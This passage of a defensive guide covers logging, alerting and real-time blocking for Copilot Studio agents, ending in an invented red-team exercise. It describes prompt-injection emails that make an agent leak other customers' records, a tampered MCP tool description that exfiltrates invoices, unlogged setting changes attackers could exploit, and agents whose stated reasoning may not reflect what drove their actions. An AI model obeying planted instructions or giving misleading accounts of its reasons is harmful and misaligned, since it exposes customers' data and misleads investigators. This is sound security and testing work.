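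Pluto Security's *Securing Copilot Studio* includes a query that lists each activity in a transcript with its type, its value type and the first 100 characters of its text. The agent's reasoning is in `value.thought`, so an investigator has to add that field to the query to see it.

Transcripts can also show which knowledge sources the agent searched, what they returned, and whether the session ended as resolved, escalated or abandoned. They include the individual steps inside a topic only if the maker turns on enhanced transcripts in the agent's advanced settings. Agents on the newer harness have no topics, so they won't have records of these steps. *Understanding the GitHub Copilot harness* (Pentyala, 2026) explains that the "Powered by" column in Copilot Studio's list of agents shows which harness an agent uses.

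The time each step takes also matters. *Open the Hood* describes a customer's agent that sometimes gave no reply. Its transcript showed a database call that took 34 seconds, a search of SharePoint sites that colleagues had emptied months before, and a fallback search that took another 62 seconds. With the time needed to write an answer, the total was about 130 seconds. Copilot Studio seems to time out after about 120 seconds, and in Teams the user then sees nothing. A red team that got no reply after sending a planted instruction could easily record the timeout as a successful defence.

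### Why the stored reasoning isn't proof

The thought next to the second lookup suggests that the agent opened customer B's record because the email mentioned a related order. That is a good lead, but it may be wrong, because Copilot Studio doesn't check the stated reason against whatever caused the model to choose that tool.

In one of Pluto's transcripts, the orchestrator explained its choice of a tool by repeating the tool's description almost word for word. A dishonest operator of an MCP server could therefore write the explanation that an investigator later reads. Pluto also inferred a silent defence that left no explicit reasoning, so an agent's stated reasons can omit something that affected its reply.

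The transcript also doesn't include the full prompt that Copilot Studio assembles for the model. Microsoft deliberately doesn't store it because it contains safety instructions. An investigator therefore can't rule out that an unrecorded part of the prompt caused the agent's behavior.

Changing one thing and running the agent again is a better way to find the cause. If the copy opens customer B's record in eight of ten runs when the sentence about the related order is present, and in none of ten runs when it is removed, the sentence almost certainly contributes to the behavior, whatever reasons the model wrote. The stored reasoning is useful for choosing which sentence to remove first.

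Some agents may not store their reasoning. *Open the Hood* says that transcripts include reasoning only when the agent uses a deep-reasoning model, and otherwise show just the plan. Pluto, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator, found reasoning throughout its transcripts. The two accounts may differ because of the model or because they were written at different times. A tester can check whether a particular agent stores its reasoning by running one test conversation.

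### Half an hour without a transcript

Pluto timed ten transcripts and found a mean delay of 30.1 minutes. Microsoft also gives a delay of about 30 minutes, counted from when the conversation goes quiet. An attacker who sends one email a minute could therefore send about 30 emails before the first transcript arrives. An attacker in a chat might delay the transcript further by continuing to write, though Pluto didn't test this.

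To see more without waiting, a tester can save a snapshot in Copilot Studio's test pane. The snapshot is a zip file that contains the conversation and the agent's configuration. It covers only conversations in the test pane, not those in the live inbox.

Application Insights receives data from live agents almost immediately, once somebody has connected them to it. Microsoft's *Capture telemetry with Application Insights* lists several optional settings that determine how much data Application Insights stores. The setting for conversation details adds the user's ID and name and the text of messages. If the company also turns on OpenTelemetry, a common format for such records, the same setting adds each tool's inputs and outputs. Without those inputs and outputs, the blue team can see that a tool ran but not which customer's record it returned. Application Insights doesn't receive the orchestrator's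 plan, so a full investigation still has to wait for the transcript.

The two sources are easy to match with the conversation's ID. A user can get the ID by typing `/debug conversationid` in the chat, and the transcript's name in Dataverse begins with it. Testers should record the ID for every attempt made through a chat. They should also run some attempts outside the test pane, because Application Insights marks test-pane conversations as design mode, and a blue team that filters out test traffic won't see them.

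The newer harness needs a different connection. Pentyala (2026) found in September that its agents can't be connected one by one, so an administrator has to set up an export for a whole environment. This export was a preview feature and worked only in Managed Environments, a paid tier with extra controls. The first data could take up to 24 hours to arrive. The records also go to a different table, `dependencies`, so a query written for an agent on the standard harness may return nothing after the company moves that agent to the newer one, even if the agent has been active.

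### Whose name is in the log

The support-desk lookup opens records with the maker's account, not the account of the person who asked for them. The next table shows what each log is likely to contain in that case.

| Log | When an employee asks in Teams | When an anonymous visitor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A scrambled ID, the same each time if the channel supplies one | A new ID for every conversation |
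| Audit event for the chat | The employee | No event |
| Application Insights | The employee's ID and name, if the company logs conversation details | A random ID for every conversation |
| The customer database's own log | The maker's account, or possibly a service account | The maker's account, or possibly a service account |

The last row is uncertain because *Gaps, Limitations & Roadmap* warned in March 2026 that logs may show a service account when an agent uses maker credentials. A service account belongs to a program, not a person, so it gives an investigator even less information. A team can find out which of the two accounts appears by running one lookup through the agent and reading the database's log.

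Suppose the database log shows the maker's account opening customer B's record at 09:14:06, on a day when the maker was on holiday. The transcript shows a lookup at the same second, and the data from the email trigger contains the sender's address. Together, the transcript and trigger data point to the sender, while the database log alone points to the maker. Thirty days later the transcript is gone, and an innocent maker may have to explain why their account opened the record. A dishonest maker could also blame the agent for a record they opened themselves.

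Matching records by time requires checking which time zone each log uses. Transcripts count seconds from midnight UTC on 1 January 1970, and audit events also use UTC. If the customer database records local time, its timestamp for the same action will differ by an hour or more.

Anonymous visitors are harder to trace. Their chats have transcripts, but each conversation gets a new ID, so ten visits by one attacker look like ten people. Their conversations also leave no audit events, because Microsoft records these only for signed-in users with a Microsoft 365 licence. Customers who email the support desk have no such licence either, so the blue team should send a test email and then search Purview for the agent's ID to see whether an email-triggered run leaves any event.

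The event, CopilotInteraction, is useful where it exists. Microsoft describes fields for the agent, the model, and the files, emails or sites that the agent opened. One flag marks each resource in which Microsoft detected an indirect injection, and another marks attempts in a user's message to get around the model's rules. A "false" flag means only that Microsoft's detector found nothing. The event contains an ID that leads to the conversation but not the text itself, and Microsoft excludes some channels.

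Entra's logs cover the agent's own account. According to Microsoft, an agent's sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, which separate people who sign in themselves, programs that sign in for a person, applications, and identities that Azure manages. The "Is Agent" filter collects these sign-ins, but it will probably miss older Copilot Studio agents because they are ordinary applications in Entra. Entra's audit log records when someone creates, changes or deletes an agent's identity. An agent that opens a record through its maker's account may leave no trace under its own account.

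### The changes that Microsoft didn't log

In August 2025, Datadog researchers found that Microsoft was not recording every important change that makers and administrators made to agents, although it promises to. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes the events that followed.

The researchers were studying CoPhish, the consent trick built on Copilot Studio, when they noticed that some changes to their agent left no event. They created a new agent and changed its sign-in setting and its connection to Application Insights. They also shared the agent and published it. After 30 minutes, the audit log contained only the agent's creation and a general record of a call to the platform. They waited 24 hours, the usual limit for late events, and nothing else arrived. Four kinds of change had gone unlogged:

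- removing or changing an agent's sign-in requirement
- changing or switching off its Application Insights logging
- sharing it with other users
- publishing a new version

An attacker with editing rights could have combined all of these changes, except sharing, to open the agent to anonymous visitors and then question it from outside. The audit log would have recorded neither the changes nor the conversation, since anonymous chats create no audit event. The transcript in Dataverse might have survived, but the blue team would have had no reason to look for it.

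Datadog reported the gap to Microsoft's Security Response Center on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it by 15 September, rated it "Important" on 23 September and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog retested and found all four events in the log. It had also reported a fifth, but Microsoft said that one was working as intended and changed its documentation to match.

On 13 November, after the repair, Datadog reported that two of the four events were missing again. These two matter most to a defender, because a change to sign-in can expose the agent and a change to Application Insights can hide what happens next. Microsoft asked for more data and in December promised another fix by 15 January. On 16 January one of the two events appeared only some of the time. Datadog sent more data, and on 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Datadog published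 its account eight days later, both events were still unreliable.

Neither company appears to have published a later retest. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*, which lists notable changes up to May 2026, doesn't mention a fix. Datadog's article is also inconsistent, because one passage recommends searching for the same two events and describes them as logging correctly.

Changes to an agent's sign-in setting may sometimes be logged under the wrong event name. In February 2026, a forum user changed this setting in a test tenant and found an event for a new icon instead (sachinajjaplar, 2026, *Copilot Studio Auditing*). If the same thing happened in Datadog's tests, a search for the correct event name would have found nothing even though the change was logged. This is a single observation, however, and Datadog doesn't mention icon events.

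Event names can also change. Microsoft's documentation now lists the Application Insights event as `BotAppInsightsUpdate`, while Datadog's article uses a longer version with a prefix. A search should match any event whose name contains "Bot", and the analyst should then check what changed.

A company can easily test whether its own tenant logs changes to an agent's sign-in setting. Someone changes the setting on a harmless agent ten times, records when, waits a day and counts the events. If two are missing, the log is unreliable. If all ten are there, up to 26 per cent of changes could still go missing, by the same calculation as for failed attacks, so the company shouldn't rely on the log alone. Comparing the settings with a saved baseline reveals a change even if it wasn't logged.

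When an event is missing, other logs can narrow down who might have made the change. Datadog suggests searching the sign-in and Graph activity logs for Copilot Studio, which appears there under its old name, Power Virtual Agents. If only three people used Copilot Studio on the evening when an agent lost its sign-in requirement, the investigator can start by questioning them.

An attacker could also change the Application Insights setting to send the records to an Azure account the attacker controls, instead of switching them off, according to Datadog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Application Insights logging modified*. The agent would keep working, and the attacker would receive a copy of its customers' messages if the company had chosen to log them.

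In February 2026, Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* reported that Purview had begun to record administrators' actions, such as deploying or removing an agent, as well as makers' changes. Topedia gives a retention period of up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence, one of Microsoft's more expensive business plans. But the licence alone may not extend retention for Copilot events. According to judeper's *Control 1.7*, an independent guide, a company has to write its own retention policy to keep them longer, and periods of up to ten years need a further paid add-on.

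### Passwords and other private data in the logs

The logs that help an investigator also contain copies of customers' data, which puts that data in new places. Pluto showed the extent of this copying with Computer Use, a tool the support-desk agent doesn't have but a maker might add to enter refunds on an old website.

Pluto had the tool fill in a public form with canaries. The session took about two minutes and left eight screenshots in Dataverse, in which every canary typed into an ordinary field was readable. In a separate test, the model typed into a password field. The browser showed dots, so the screenshot didn't reveal the password. But the model's description of its actions included the password in plain text, and Copilot Studio saved that description in the transcript, where anyone with access can read it.

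Microsoft said in February 2026 that credentials stored in Copilot Studio are encrypted and never reach the model. This is compatible with Pluto's result, because the model itself typed Pluto's canary. Stored credentials are therefore probably safer than a password in the agent's instructions. A team that uses them can check by storing a canary password, running the tool once and searching the transcript for it.

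Pluto created an account with only the System Customizer role, which companies often give to developers, and used it to download a screenshot from another maker's session. The file was identical to the one the maker could download. Microsoft's slide presentation *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* says that only the agent's owner can see the screenshots. The slide may describe the history page in Copilot Studio, while Pluto read the underlying database. System Customizers can read everyone's screenshots but not everyone's transcripts, and Support Users can read everyone's transcripts but not everyone's screenshots, so an access review has to include both roles.

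Pluto and Microsoft also disagree about how long screenshots last. Pluto found no expiry date in the table and no setting in the maker's pages, and concluded that Copilot Studio keeps them indefinitely. Microsoft documents a default of seven days, which an administrator can change in the Power Platform admin center. Pluto doesn't mention checking there, and Microsoft may have added the setting after Pluto's test. The age of the oldest screenshot in the table will show which description fits. A short period doesn't remove every copy, because Microsoft says transcripts keep their own screenshots regardless of this setting.

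Ordinary transcripts are sensitive too. Copilot Studio scrambles the user's ID, but a customer who writes to the support desk usually includes a name, an address and an order number in the message. If the agent looks up the wrong customer, the transcript may also contain that person's details, and the orchestrator's reasoning may repeat them. Connecting more security tools creates more copies of this data. Microsoft's connector for Sentinel, where many companies collect their security logs, copies the text of users' prompts into a table there. *Gaps, Limitations & Roadmap* advises companies to mask that text and restrict who can open the table.

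A company can stop saving transcripts, but it would lose the only complete record of an attack, and turning them back on doesn't recover the conversations in between. If it keeps them for years, a stolen support account would expose years of customers' messages. The default of 30 days is short for an investigation. If a customer complains after six weeks that a stranger has their address, the audit events may still show who changed the agent, but the conversation is gone.

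For the support desk, it seems reasonable to keep the 30-day retention period, or perhaps extend it to 90 days, and to copy any transcript connected to a complaint or an alert into a separate store that only investigators can open. Administrators can change the period by replacing the job that deletes old transcripts. The red team should delete its own canary conversations after the report. Any real password that has appeared in a transcript needs changing, because someone may have read it before the transcript was deleted.

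## How do defenders turn logs into alerts and blocks?

Logs help an investigator after a customer complains. To notice an attack sooner, the blue team writes alert rules, which are saved searches that run on a schedule and notify an analyst of any match. Copilot Studio can also send a tool call to a security service, which checks it and can block it before it runs.

### Three kinds of alert

An attack can leave signs in the agent's settings, in a conversation, or in a system the agent uses. Here is one rule for each, written for the support desk.

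| Kind of alert | Rule in plain words | Data source | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky change to an agent | The agent stops requiring sign-in, its logging changes, or it gains a tool, a subagent or a reworded tool description | Microsoft 365 audit events and the daily comparison with the saved baseline | A maker opens a demo page for an hour, or an MCP operator corrects a spelling mistake |
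| Odd behaviour in a conversation | One conversation opens the records of more than one customer, or the agent emails an address other than the sender's | Transcripts, or Application Insights if it stores tool inputs | A couple ask about both their orders, or a customer wants the answer sent to a work address |
| Odd activity in a connected system | The account behind the lookup opens more than 60 different customer records in an hour | The customer database's own log | A lorry breaks down and its customers all write at once, or the maker exports a report |

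The audit log alone isn't enough for the first rule, because Datadog Security Labs found the events for sign-in and logging changes unreliable, and an MCP operator can reword a description on a server outside the tenant. Companies with the licence can also compare Defender's snapshots, using a query Trent gives in a newsletter guide to Defender. Datadog also suggests an alert for unusually many publishing or sharing events, which might reveal someone using a stolen account to alter many agents. When any of these alerts fires, the analyst should phone the maker, because an attacker who controls the maker's account could answer an email.

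The second rule depends on how soon the data arrives. *Control 1.8*, part of an independent guide for financial firms, sets a response time of 15 minutes for customer-facing agents. Transcripts arrive about half an hour late, so a team that relies on them can't meet that target. It needs Application Insights or Defender for the alert and can use the transcript later to investigate.

Unlike the other two rules, the database rule works even if the agent is missing from every inventory. However, it can't separate the support-desk agent's lookups from its maker's, because they share an account. If the busiest hour of the past month had 40 lookups, a threshold of 60 lookups an hour leaves some room for busier hours, but an attacker who takes 59 records an hour can collect 1,416 in a day without an alert. A second limit for the whole day would catch this.

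### Why the order of events matters

Suppose a stranger emails the support desk, the agent opens 80 customer records, and it then sends a reply to an address that has never written in. Together and in that order, these events suggest a theft. Each could be innocent on its own, since strangers email the support desk all day, a wholesaler may ask about dozens of orders, and every new customer has a new address.

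A rule for the whole sequence produces far fewer alerts than a rule for any one part. Suppose the agent opens more than five records in 1 of every 100 conversations and sends mail to a new address in 1 of every 20. In 10,000 conversations, a rule for the first condition would match 100 and a rule for the second would match 500. If the two are unrelated, a rule that requires both would match only about five. They're probably related, because a wholesaler who asks about many orders may also want a copy sent to a colleague, so the team should count the matches in old logs before relying on that figure.

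The order of events matters as well as their combination. An agent that emails a new customer and later opens 80 records for a report can't have put those records in that email. The rule should therefore require the email from outside to come first, then the lookup, then the outgoing message.

The rule can link events within one conversation by the conversation's ID. The database log probably doesn't contain that ID, so the rule has to match its entries by account and time. Microsoft says Defender can do some of this linking itself, by combining a blocked agent action with signals from email, accounts, computers and cloud services in one incident.

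An attacker can also spread the sequence over several conversations. Zenity's first email to its copy of the McKinsey agent only asked for the names of the knowledge sources, and a later email used them. A rule that checks one conversation at a time would not connect the two emails. Microsoft describes a similar case in which an attacker questions a public chatbot about its abilities before trying to extract customer data, and says Defender blocks the tool calls that result from the probing. The blue team can look for such sequences by grouping a week of the support desk's conversations by sender, but this won't help against an attacker who uses a new address for every email.

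A rule that detects bulk lookups won't help against someone who steals one record per email. A useful rule for that attack would check whether the agent opened a record belonging to someone other than the sender.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary conversations, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents hold 10,000 conversations a day, two of which are attacks. A rule that detects 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would raise about 100 false alarms a day and, on average, fewer than two correct ones.

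True alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

False alarms: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About one alert in 57 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take 17 hours to review. Within days, analysts will start closing alerts unread, and the actual detection rate will fall far below 90 per cent.

A rule that caught every attack would give 2 true alerts instead of 1.8, with the same 100 false alarms. Checking fewer harmless conversations helps more. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 conversations involve a risky pair of tools, such as a customer lookup followed by an email to an address the model chose. The next table applies the same rule to these 500.

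| What the rule checks | Attacks it could see | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 conversations | 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| The 500 with risky tools | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |
| The same 500, but one attacker leaks data through a chat reply | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |
| The same 500, with one attack a month | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.6% |

The workload in the second row takes an analyst a little over an hour a day, but the third row shows that the rule misses any attack that doesn't use the listed tools. The team therefore has to choose the tools from the agent's settings and include replies to anonymous visitors.

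The last row is probably closer to most companies' experience than two attacks a day. At that rate, the analyst reads about 150 false alarms for each real attack. Only a rule with almost no false alarms is worth waking somebody for. A company can build one with canaries, such as invented customers in the live database, because nobody has an ordinary reason to open their records. If one record in every hundred is invented, a thief who takes 100 records at random opens at least one canary 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^100). The database's owner would have to keep these customers out of invoices and reports, and a legitimate export of the whole table would still set off the alert.

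A team can estimate a new rule's false-alarm rate by running the rule on last month's logs before switching it on. Those logs may contain no attacks, so the team has to send test attacks of its own to measure the detection rate.

### How real-time protection works

An alert about a stolen record usually arrives after the theft, so real-time protection checks an action before it happens. When the orchestrator in Copilot Studio is about to use a tool, it sends a description of the planned call to a security service, which returns a decision to allow or block the call. The company can use Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or a service it built itself.

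According to Microsoft, the request contains:

- the user's message and the recent chat history
- the orchestrator's stated reason for choosing the tool
- the results of earlier tools
- the tool's name, description and proposed inputs
- the IDs of the agent, conversation, user and trigger, where they exist

In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The "to" field contains the customer's address, but the blind-copy field contains a stranger's. The service receives both addresses in the proposed inputs and blocks the call, so the email isn't sent. The agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked. If the service allows the call, the user notices nothing.

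At the support desk, the earlier results matter most. When the agent is about to send its reply, the service receives the 80 records the lookup returned and the address the model chose, so a single request contains most of the suspicious sequence. A company that writes its own service could catch this without a language model by blocking any email addressed to someone other than the original sender, provided the request includes the sender's address. Microsoft's Defender researchers mention "context from the triggering email", so a tester should look at a real request to see what that covers.

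The company can't choose which data Copilot Studio shares. In its September 2025 announcement, Microsoft advised organisations to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable sharing all the data, since an outside provider may store it in another region. Every tool call would send customers' messages and records to that provider, so the privacy staff should approve the feature first.

The service has one second to answer, and Microsoft's documentation is unclear about what happens if it is late. One page says administrators can choose how the agent handles late answers and errors, with "Allow the agent to respond" as the default and "Block the query" as the alternative. But a note further down that page says the agent goes ahead if no decision arrives within a second, and Microsoft's page for developers also says that no answer counts as "allow". Pangea, a security company whose product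 connects to this feature, says Copilot Studio applies the administrator's setting after a timeout. A company that chooses "Block the query" should test it by connecting the copy of the agent to a dummy service that waits two seconds before answering.

Blocking interrupts the agent's work but reduces the risk of a leak. *Control 1.8* recommends it for any agent that a team shares or customers use. It seems the better choice for the support desk, because nobody can recall a stolen record. An hour without replies would annoy people, but staff could answer the waiting emails afterwards. Blocking also stops an attack that could otherwise get through by sending something too long for the service to read in time.

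### What real-time protection misses

Copilot Studio runs the check only on agents that use generative orchestration, where the model plans the steps, and not on classic agents, whose topics decide the order. An administrator turns the check on for an environment or a group of environments, so it doesn't cover agents built elsewhere. As of May 2026, *Control 1.8* still described the feature as possibly in preview and advised firms to confirm its status before using it in production.

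The service can only allow or block a whole call. Pangea points out that a rule meant to remove a password from an email would report the problem but let the email through. Pangea's product also doesn't scan tool results, because Copilot Studio contacts it only before a tool runs. A service could check those results when the next tool call arrives, but in a web chat there may be no next call. If the agent looks up a record and includes it in its reply, the stranger has the data, and the service may have received only a harmless-looking lookup request.

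Microsoft's Defender researchers illustrate the feature with invented scenarios. In one, Defender stops the finance agent before it searches its knowledge for confidential material. In another, an agent has already read a sensitive file, and Defender blocks the email that would have leaked it. The scenarios show where Defender can intervene, but the researchers don't report how often it catches such attacks or how often it blocks legitimate activity.

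A block should also produce an alert, because it may be a sign of an attempted attack. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that without the Microsoft 365 connector, Defender keeps blocking but shows no alerts in its portal. With the connector, the alert for a blocked action is only informational, a level that many teams filter out. *Control 1.8* adds that blocked prompts don't always appear in Defender's hunting tables, a problem Microsoft has acknowledged. For companies that keep their logs in Sentinel, Verboon's *Copilot Defender Threat Protection* (May 2026) provides a query that lists blocked actions by the detection behind them, such as "secret leakage" or "unsafe tool invocation". Defenders can trigger a block on a test agent to see whether it appears in the portal, the hunting tables or Sentinel.

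Agent 365 has its own real-time protection, separate from the one in Copilot Studio. Microsoft says it inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses, which would close some of the gaps above. But Trent explains that it covers only tools that run through Microsoft's Work IQ MCP servers or through a company's own MCP servers registered with Agent 365. The support desk's lookup and email tools are ordinary connectors, so it probably wouldn't cover them. The default rule only records suspicious actions, so an administrator has to add rules to block them. Trent recommends starting with the recording rule, then blocking the clearest threats, then blocking more as confidence grows.

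Some companies may believe they have blocks that no longer work. Microsoft announced that blocking rules in Agent 365 would stop being enforced on 1 July 2026 and that customers would have to recreate them. Since then, Agent 365 has recorded matches to such rules as searchable "behaviours" instead of alerts, so nobody is notified unless the team writes a rule for those records. In the same guide, Microsoft lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents among the features that need an Agent 365 licence from 1 July, but says the existing version in Defender for Cloud Apps stays unchanged for customers who use it. Teams can find out whether a block works more quickly by making a harmless call that it should stop than by reading the documentation.

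### Is a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks any use?

Defender's check, Copilot Studio's built-in defences and most similar products are filters that classify messages or actions as malicious or not, and they sometimes make mistakes. Willison (2025) objects that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent that gets through.

Willison was answering an article in *The Economist* that compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built bridges stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. The article recommended the same redundancy for software built on language models. Willison agreed with that as general advice but not for security. His objection makes sense because attackers deliberately search for weaknesses. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 200 independent attempts give the attacker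 an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Willison's best evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, it tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. Attackers who could adjust their attempts broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. About 500 people competing for a $20,000 prize defeated all 12. A vendor's 99 per cent success rate may therefore hold only for the attacks in the vendor's own test.

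Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* gives evidence on the other side. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Nobody got the secret in about 6,000 attempts, which would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent if the attempts were independent. But the assistant had instructions never to reveal the secret because of an email. A support desk can't have such a rule, since its job is to send out customers' details in answer to emails. Its model has to decide which details each person may have, which is a harder judgement.

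Supporters of filters recommend using more than one, but a second filter helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and filters tend to do so. Pluto's ordinary business wording, for example, got past both of Copilot Studio's defences. If two filters each let 1 per cent of attacks through and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.01 per cent of attacks pass both, and an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 2 per cent chance of success. If half of the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second, 0.5 per cent get through, and the attacker's chance over 200 tries rises to 63 per cent.

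Layers work better when they do different jobs. If an attacker needs about 100 attempts to beat a filter, about 99 are blocked first, and a team with an alert for blocked attempts can shut the inbox to that sender on the third. If the database also limits each conversation to one customer's record, the attempt that succeeds yields one record instead of 80. Both layers reduce the harm when the filter fails, though they don't make it more accurate. Willison and the defenders of layers are close to agreement here, because the limit on records doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Much of their remaining disagreement concerns companies that buy a filter but leave all three of Willison's ingredients in place.

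### Filters compared with limits and approval

Meta turned this argument into a design rule. Its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until filters can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison welcomed the rule because, unlike the lethal trifecta, it covers more than data theft.

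The support-desk agent has all three. Its company could respond in several ways.

| Measure | At the support desk | Can an attacker get past it by rewording the email? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A security service judges each tool call | Yes | Some honest customers get no answer |
| Fixed limit | The database returns only the sender's record, and replies go only to the sender | No | Customers who write from another address need a person's help |
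| Removing a tool | The agent loses the lookup and answers only general questions | No | Staff answer every question about a particular order |
| Approval | An employee reads each reply before it leaves | Sometimes, if the reply looks normal | Staff time |

Filters remain the easiest measure to add, since an administrator can turn one on for a whole environment without changing any agent. That suits a company with hundreds of agents that nobody has reviewed yet. Removing a tool reduces an agent's usefulness the most, but it is the easiest measure to verify, because a reviewer only has to read the list of tools.

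Approval is often less safe than it sounds. If the support desk sends 500 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, approval takes more than four hours. Someone who has approved 300 harmless replies is unlikely to read the next one closely, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its own rule can fail. The company could ask for approval only when a conversation opens more than one customer's record or the reply goes to a new address. If that happens 25 times a day, the employee has about 12 minutes of reading and is more likely to notice an unusual reply. The alert rule for odd conversations then becomes a check that runs before the email is sent.

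Vendors have begun to add limits that don't depend on a message's wording. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a preview rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from using email from outside domains in its answers. The rule sorts messages by where they came from, so clever phrasing doesn't get an email past it. Microsoft plans to release it fully in late January 2027. The rule covers Microsoft's ready-made assistant, which can work without email from strangers, but a support desk needs to read that email.

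In October 2026, Microsoft also announced Dynamic Permissions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that an agent would get only the access a task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and that high-impact actions could require a person's approval. Company policies would also stop an agent from getting access that its user doesn't have. When an employee uses an agent, that limit would remove the excess access that the two-account test measures. The support desk's customers have no account in the company, so the administrator would still have to decide what the agent may open when a stranger asks a question.

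## What does a joint exercise look like from first test to repaired agent?

In a joint exercise, the red team announces each attack and finishes by repeating the attacks on the repaired agent. The example below is invented, including its times and counts. A company spends two days in June testing a copy of its support-desk agent, with 2,000 made-up customers, a mail sink and Defender's real-time check switched on. The copy is in an ordinary environment because a developer environment would not store transcripts. The written agreement allows 200 test emails.

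### The tests

Each test starts from a claim that somebody in the company believes about the agent.

| Claim tested | Red team's action | Evidence the blue team should see | What it saw | Gap | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get answers about their own parcels | Sends five ordinary emails | One lookup and one reply each | Exactly that | None | None | Five correct answers |
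| A customer can't get another customer's record | Sends 30 emails that ask, in ordinary business wording, for a second customer's details | An alert for a conversation that opens two customers' records | Nothing, although four replies contained another customer's canary | The rule ignores conversations with ten records or fewer | The database returns only the sender's record, and the rule starts at two | No leaks in 30 emails, and an alert for each of seven refused lookups |
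| The agent writes only to the person who wrote in | Sends ten emails that ask for a copy to another address | Blocked tool calls, with alerts | Six blocked calls, but no alerts in the analysts' queue | The queue hides informational alerts | The sender's address fills the recipient field, and the queue shows blocks | Ten replies to the sender only, and an alert within three minutes when a test agent sets off a block |
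| The blue team hears of a bulk lookup within 15 minutes | Sends one email that makes the agent open 25 records | An alert within 15 minutes | An alert after 38 minutes | The rule reads transcripts, which arrive late | The rule reads Application Insights | An alert after six minutes |
| Nobody can remove the sign-in requirement unnoticed | Removes it and publishes the copy | An audit event and a difference from the saved baseline | No audit event, but the daily comparison found the change after 17 hours | The audit log missed it, and the comparison runs too rarely | The comparison runs every hour | Found after 40 minutes, still with no audit event |

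The exercise includes ordinary emails because the agent would have scored perfectly on the leak test even if the new database limit had stopped customers from getting their own records.

Four of the 30 emails caused leaks, so the attack succeeded about 13 per cent of the time. If the repair had done nothing, 30 attacks in a row would fail only 1.4 per cent of the time. The database limit is more reassuring, though, because no wording should get past it.

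Microsoft describes a leak that would be just as hard to see, based on techniques its incident responders have observed. A finance team's Copilot Studio agent uses an outside MCP server to check suppliers' bank details. Someone changes the server's tool description so that the agent also collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them with its request. The analyst who asked about a supplier gets a normal answer. With default settings there may be no alert, because the agent was allowed to take every step.

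### Is it an incident?

At 11:00 the red team reveals the four leaks, and both teams treat them as though the customers were real. Because nobody broke into anything, they first have to agree that the leaks count as an incident. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST, the US standards agency, that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The company therefore needs its own definition, and it could define an incident as any reply containing data that the recipient has no right to see.

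Official guidance gives little detail on what to do next. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to develop and test procedures for a compromised agent, but doesn't give the steps. NIST's *AI Incident Response* sets out a plan to update response practice for attacks on AI. The most complete playbook from a standards body is *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under OASIS.

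Its sample playbook for prompt injection needs adapting before a support desk can use it. Depending on how the injection arrived, the responder suspends the user's session, filters the retrieved document or disables the agent. An email is both a user's message and a document, so the responder could choose to suspend the session, and the attacker's next email would start another one. The playbook also has the responder record the injection's details only after containment, although the same framework recommends making forensic copies first.

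### Saving the records

The teams copy first whatever they could lose first:

1. the agent's settings, because the repair will overwrite them
2. the incoming emails and the replies, because a helpful colleague may tidy the inbox
3. the transcripts, which Dataverse deletes after 30 days by default
4. the database log and Application Insights, for as long as the company keeps them
5. the audit events, which last 180 days

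The Coalition for Secure AI stresses keeping the model's raw output, since running the same email again may produce a different reply. *The Microsoft Copilot Data Exposure Playbook*, from the vendor Metomic, also recommends documenting everything the assistant produced, including chat exports. The copies belong where neither the maker nor the agent can write to them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

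Copying first makes sense here because the last planted email went out at 10:29. An attack still under way, at one email a minute and a 13 per cent success rate, would expose about one more customer's record during ten minutes of copying. In that case, the team should save the settings, which takes a minute or two with a prepared script, then switch off the trigger and copy the rest.

### Containing the agent

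Microsoft documents what quarantine does for users. Much of the rest of this table is inferred from how Copilot Studio works, so a drill on the copy should confirm it.

| Step | What it stops | What it breaks | What it might destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the email trigger | New emails starting the agent | Customers wait for staff to answer | Nothing stored, but the agent may process the waiting emails, planted ones included, when the trigger comes back |
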